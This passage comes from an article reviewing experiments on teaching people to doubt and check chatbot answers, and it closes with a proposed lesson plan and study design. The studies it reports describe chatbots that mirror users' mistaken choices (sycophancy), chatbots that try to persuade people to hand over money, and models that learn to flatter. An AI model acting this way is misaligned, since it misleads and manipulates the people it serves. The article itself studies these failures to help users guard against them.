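Longer courses don't remove the problem either. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had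 planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the rest, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 28 points on each.

The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show that the course was useless. Untrained doctors might have done even worse.

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then had them rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy hadn't changed. The students could tell that the chatbot had swayed them, but apparently not whether it had made them more accurate. This study also had no comparison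 group without the lecture.

### A two-hour workshop in a French school

An experiment in a French middle school had better results, though it tested a different skill. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop for students aged about 13 to 15. Students learned how LLMs generate text and why fluent answers can be wrong. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

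Two days later, the students had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with an LLM, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three of the prompts were good and three left out information the chatbot needed, but the students didn't know this. They could use the suggested prompt or write their own, and could ask follow-up questions before writing an answer in their own words.

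The analysis covers 76 students who took the workshop and 40 who did the same problems without it.

| Outcome | Workshop | No workshop | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a vague prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% | Odds ratio 0.47 |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% | Not significant |
| Asked a follow-up after accepting a vague prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% | d = 0.80 |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 | Rank-biserial r = 0.23 |

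(A rank-biserial correlation of 0.23 means that, in a random pair with one student from each group, the workshop student scores higher about 61% of the time, counting ties as half.)

Workshop students' judgements of whether an answer was correct also depended more on whether the prompt was good. When students who had not taken the workshop replaced a good prompt with their own, their answers were 4.3 points worse on average, a drop not seen among workshop students.

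It is less clear whether the workshop taught students to recognise bad prompts. Their sensitivity, a measure of how well their choices separated good prompts from vague ones, was higher (0.53 against 0.28), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues suggest the workshop helped students act on doubts they would have had anyway.

Which classes took the workshop depended on the school's timetable. The analysis accounted for repeated answers from the same student but not for students sharing a class, so a difference between a few classes or teachers could look like an effect of the workshop. Another 27 students took the workshop but missed the test.

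The measured outcomes also cover little of what over-reliance involves. The researchers didn't plant false answers or test whether students looked anything up, and they say checking facts against outside sources was beyond the workshop's scope. A follow-up question can supply information missing from a vague prompt, but it won't reliably expose an invented reference. Students who practise only on bad prompts might conclude that a good prompt guarantees a good answer, though nobody tested this.

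### Teaching people where a chatbot fails

A failure pattern is a type of question that a model often gets wrong. If users know the pattern, they can doubt the model's answers to those questions and accept the others. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues taught people such patterns for GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice exam questions, but this didn't improve people's accuracy when they answered with the model's help. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues investigated why.

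They set two requirements for a pattern worth teaching:

- Coverage = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ all of the model's wrong answers
- Error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ right answers that fit it

Suppose a housing charity tests its chatbot on 1,000 questions from tenants and finds 100 wrong answers. The charity might consider three patterns in these invented figures.

| Pattern | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
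|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything about the law | 90 | 510 | 90% | 0.18 |
| Notice periods in Scotland | 20 | 20 | 20% | 1.0 |
| Houseboats | 3 | 1 | 3% | 3.0 |

The law pattern covers nearly all the errors, but a tenant who followed it would check 600 answers to find 90 mistakes. Answers that fit the houseboat pattern are usually wrong, but hardly anyone will need that pattern. Only the Scottish pattern meets both requirements. A tenant who followed it would check 40 answers and find errors in half of them.

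Someone who has learned the Scottish pattern still faces 80 wrong answers among the other 960, or one in twelve. A teacher who lists error patterns should therefore say that answers that fit none of them can also be wrong.

Stringham and colleagues used a minimum error ratio of 0.5, meaning that at least one answer in three is wrong. That threshold is sensible for telling people to avoid a chatbot altogether, but too high for telling them to check its answers. The train passenger in the earlier example gained from a two-minute check if the chance of an error was above 4%, an error ratio of about 0.04.

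The earlier teaching attempt probably failed at the stage where software describes what the wrong answers have in common. There were patterns to describe, since every maths subject and two health subjects in the exam questions reached the 0.5 level for GPT-3.5. Stringham and colleagues compared the descriptions with known patterns, using a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The method from the 2023 study scored between 2.4 and 3.1 on GPT-3.5's exam errors, and descriptions that scored 3 often omitted something important. Simply giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they shared produced descriptions that scored about 4.5 for maths, but at best 3.5 for health.

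They then kept the questions and flawed patterns from the 2023 study but changed the measure. The original researchers had counted how many questions people got right with the model's help. A lesson can succeed without raising that number, because someone may realise that the model will fail on a statistics question and still be unable to answer it. Stringham and colleagues instead asked 20 people whether they would use AI for each of 20 questions, before and after the lesson. Eighteen became better at anticipating the model's errors, and the average improvement was large (d = 0.88).

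The result is encouraging but weak. The study had no untaught group, and participants saw the same questions twice. They were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, because online recruits in a pilot had mostly misunderstood the task or not taken it seriously. Accuracy rose even on questions that fitted none of the taught patterns, from 0% to 63%, so something other than recognising the patterns must have contributed.

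The lesson reduced accuracy in some subjects, from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on questions about machine learning. Learners seem to have applied patterns to questions that didn't fit them. A lesson therefore needs to include practice at deciding whether a question fits a pattern, with some questions that only appear to fit.

### Teaching people not to lead the chatbot

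Training can also try to reduce errors at their source. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people with little chatbot experience did survival exercises, which involve ranking options by their value in an emergency. They made their own ranking, discussed it with GPT-4o and then submitted a final one. They did this twice before training and twice after.

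All 60 participants watched a video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. Then 28 of them learned general rules for writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned to keep their own assumptions out of a prompt and to ask for criticism and evidence.

After users had the sycophancy training, the chatbot was much less likely to put a user's wrong choice at the same position in its ranking (odds ratio 0.26, compared with the change in the other group). But it was just as likely to include that choice somewhere. For example, if a user wrongly ranked a compass third, the chatbot might now rank it fifth instead of leaving it out of its top six. Koyuturk and colleagues call this an improvement in the AI's advice, but they report no significant gain in how well its rankings matched those of experts. Users' final rankings didn't improve either.

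Final rankings were worse when errors did carry over into the chatbot's advice. Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that the model may repeat a user's choices simply because they are in the conversation, without any tendency to please. If so, asking it to be critical can help only to a limited extent.

The comparison is less certain than it looks from the odds ratio, because the group that received the sycophancy training had shown more of this mirroring beforehand. Some of the drop may have been a return to a more typical level.

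### Playing the part of a model in training

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) taught people how LLMs work by having them act as one. Players of their game, LLMimic, spend about 15 minutes choosing likely next words, copying model answers and then choosing the response that a reward system rates highest. A wrong choice raises their "loss", the penalty that training is meant to reduce. The game also shows how a model can learn to flatter or persuade.

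In the study, 274 participants either played the game or watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each then talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to give to a children's charity, hand over money for no stated reason or choose a particular hotel. No real money changed hands. Players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than those who watched the video (odds ratio 0.58), but the true reduction could be between 4% and 65%.

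The outcome measured is persuasion, which is weak evidence of whether players would accept a wrong opening time. People can refuse a request for money because they don't want to pay, but to spot a false claim they have to know the facts or check them.

It is also unclear why the game worked. Players rated their own knowledge of AI higher than the video group did, but those ratings didn't predict who resisted. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. The game's examples of manipulation may have helped more than its explanation of training, and an experiment could test this by leaving the examples out.

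### General distrust or better judgement

Taken at face value, the results show that the Estonian text raised the rejection rate by 7 percentage points for wrong answers and by 18 for right ones. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, users would catch less than one extra error per 100 questions and reject about 16 more right answers.

The French workshop had a better balance, with students rejecting 15 percentage points more of the vague prompts but only 5 points more of the good ones. They had practised telling the two apart, and when in doubt they could rewrite the prompt or ask another question, whereas the Estonian students could only refuse.

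Whether users can check an answer they doubt may matter as much as what the lesson teaches. Checking a correct answer takes only a minute or two, but a user who rejects it goes without the correct answer. Lessons should therefore teach people to check answers they doubt whenever they can.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their game also reduced persuasion for good causes. Players did show some signs of judgement. They rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than the video group did, and among people who agreed to pay, players gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no reason for asking. The payment comparisons leave out everyone who refused, so they are only suggestive.

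### Whether lessons last

None of these experiments shows that a lesson lasts. The French students took their test two days after the lesson, and the experiments with the Estonian text, the failure patterns, the sycophancy training and the role-play tested people in the same session. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) studied a different kind of help, but it gives some reason for caution. People judged possible misinformation more accurately while a chatbot helped them, but their accuracy without it declined over four weeks.

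Lessons can also go out of date while people still remember them. On a set of school maths problems, Stringham and colleagues found five skills worth warning GPT-3.5 users about, which together covered 37.6% of the model's errors. For GPT-4o they found only one, covering 11.2%. As a model improves, each pattern may account for fewer of its errors, and a user who remembers the old list will reject good answers. The Estonian text's examples of failed logic puzzles date from 2024. Leading models now solve far harder mathematics, so the same examples would teach users to rely on them too little.

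An explanation of how chatbots work stays accurate for longer, but it can also become outdated. The Estonian students read that ChatGPT relies solely on its training text, which isn't true of a chatbot that searches the web. Chen and colleagues' video on next-word prediction is still accurate, but overall it didn't change how often people agreed with a chatbot.

Lessons on how to check a chatbot's answers should go out of date most slowly, because comparing a claim with its source works whichever model wrote it. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) recommends adjusting how much to check based on how well each tool has done on each task, but always checking every reference an AI generates. For the lessons that do change with the model, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest giving the public plain reports of what to expect from it, since few people know what a benchmark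 score means for their own questions.

### A 90-minute lesson plan

This plan is for about 20 people who will use the same chatbot at work or in a course. It combines parts of the lessons above, and nobody has tested the combination.

Before the session, the teacher collects about 200 real questions from such users, runs them through the current version of the chatbot and has someone who knows the subject mark the answers. The teacher then looks for one or two patterns with enough coverage and a high enough error ratio. If the chatbot gets only 20 questions wrong, a pattern that covers a fifth of the errors is based on just four answers, so it is worth testing more questions of that type before teaching the pattern.

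1. *Explain an error (10 minutes).* Everyone writes down where they think a particular answer came from and how it could be wrong. The teacher keeps the replies, which show the folk theories in the room.
2. *See how it works (10 minutes).* With web search turned off, the group asks for an article on a very narrow subject, in several new conversations, and looks up the results. They repeat this with search on. The teacher explains that the chatbot composes the text in both cases, but has retrieved pages to draw on in the second.
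3. *Learn where it fails (15 minutes).* The teacher presents the patterns on a sheet with the product's name and the date. Learners sort ten questions by whether they fit, including some near misses. The sheet also lists questions the chatbot answered reliably.
4. *Practise checking (40 minutes).* Learners work through ten answers, four of them wrong. One cites an invented article, one relies on an old page, one misreports a real page and one gives in to a user's mistaken objection. For each answer, learners look for the supporting passage in an outside source, decide whether to accept the answer and then find out whether they were right.
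5. *Discuss both kinds of mistake (15 minutes).* The group goes over the wrong answers that people accepted and the right ones they rejected. Hayden and colleagues also recommend pairing practice with a discussion led by a teacher.

Training should show users wrong answers to well-written prompts as well as poor ones. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a classroom tool that gives students fluent but false replies so that they encounter errors while they work. The tool gives these replies only when a student has set up the chatbot badly and stops once the set-up improves, so students could reasonably infer that careful instructions prevent errors.

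Checks should also be quick enough that people keep using them outside the classroom. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A two-minute limit on each check would make learners find the shortest one that works.

### A test of the lesson

Asking people whether the lesson helped would be a poor way to test it. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of students endorsed verifying AI output, but they reported less progress in judging whether it was accurate. In the French experiment, students' self-reported attitudes to AI and skill with it were almost uncorrelated with their scores (0.01).

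In a better test, researchers would randomly assign people to this lesson or to an equally long one on writing prompts. Two weeks later, without mentioning the lesson, they would give everyone 20 questions with a chatbot's answers and free access to the web. Four of the answers would be wrong, and only two of those would fit the patterns taught in the lesson. Three months later, the researchers would repeat the test with new questions and the model current at that time.

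Studies of user training should record which sources people open and what final answer they give, because people may notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that grades teaching videos, experts agreed less with planted errors than with correct output but rarely changed their own ratings.

The test needs far more people than the Estonian study had. Over-reliance there varied between students with a standard deviation of about 29 points. With that much variation, and the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number needed in each group is roughly

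16 × 29² ÷ (difference in points)².

A study would need about 135 people per group to detect a 10-point fall in over-reliance, and about 60 to detect a 15-point fall. With 18 per group, as in the Estonian study, it would be likely to detect only a fall of about 27 points or more.

The researchers should decide in advance how to read the results.

| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Likely meaning |
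|---|---|---|
| Fewer | About the same | The lesson improved people's judgement |
| Fewer, but only where a taught pattern fits | About the same | People learned the list and will need a new one when the model changes |
| Fewer | More | The lesson spread distrust, which pays only if errors are common or costly |
| About the same, with more sources opened | About the same | People check more, but their checks don't expose the errors |
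| About the same | More | The lesson did harm |
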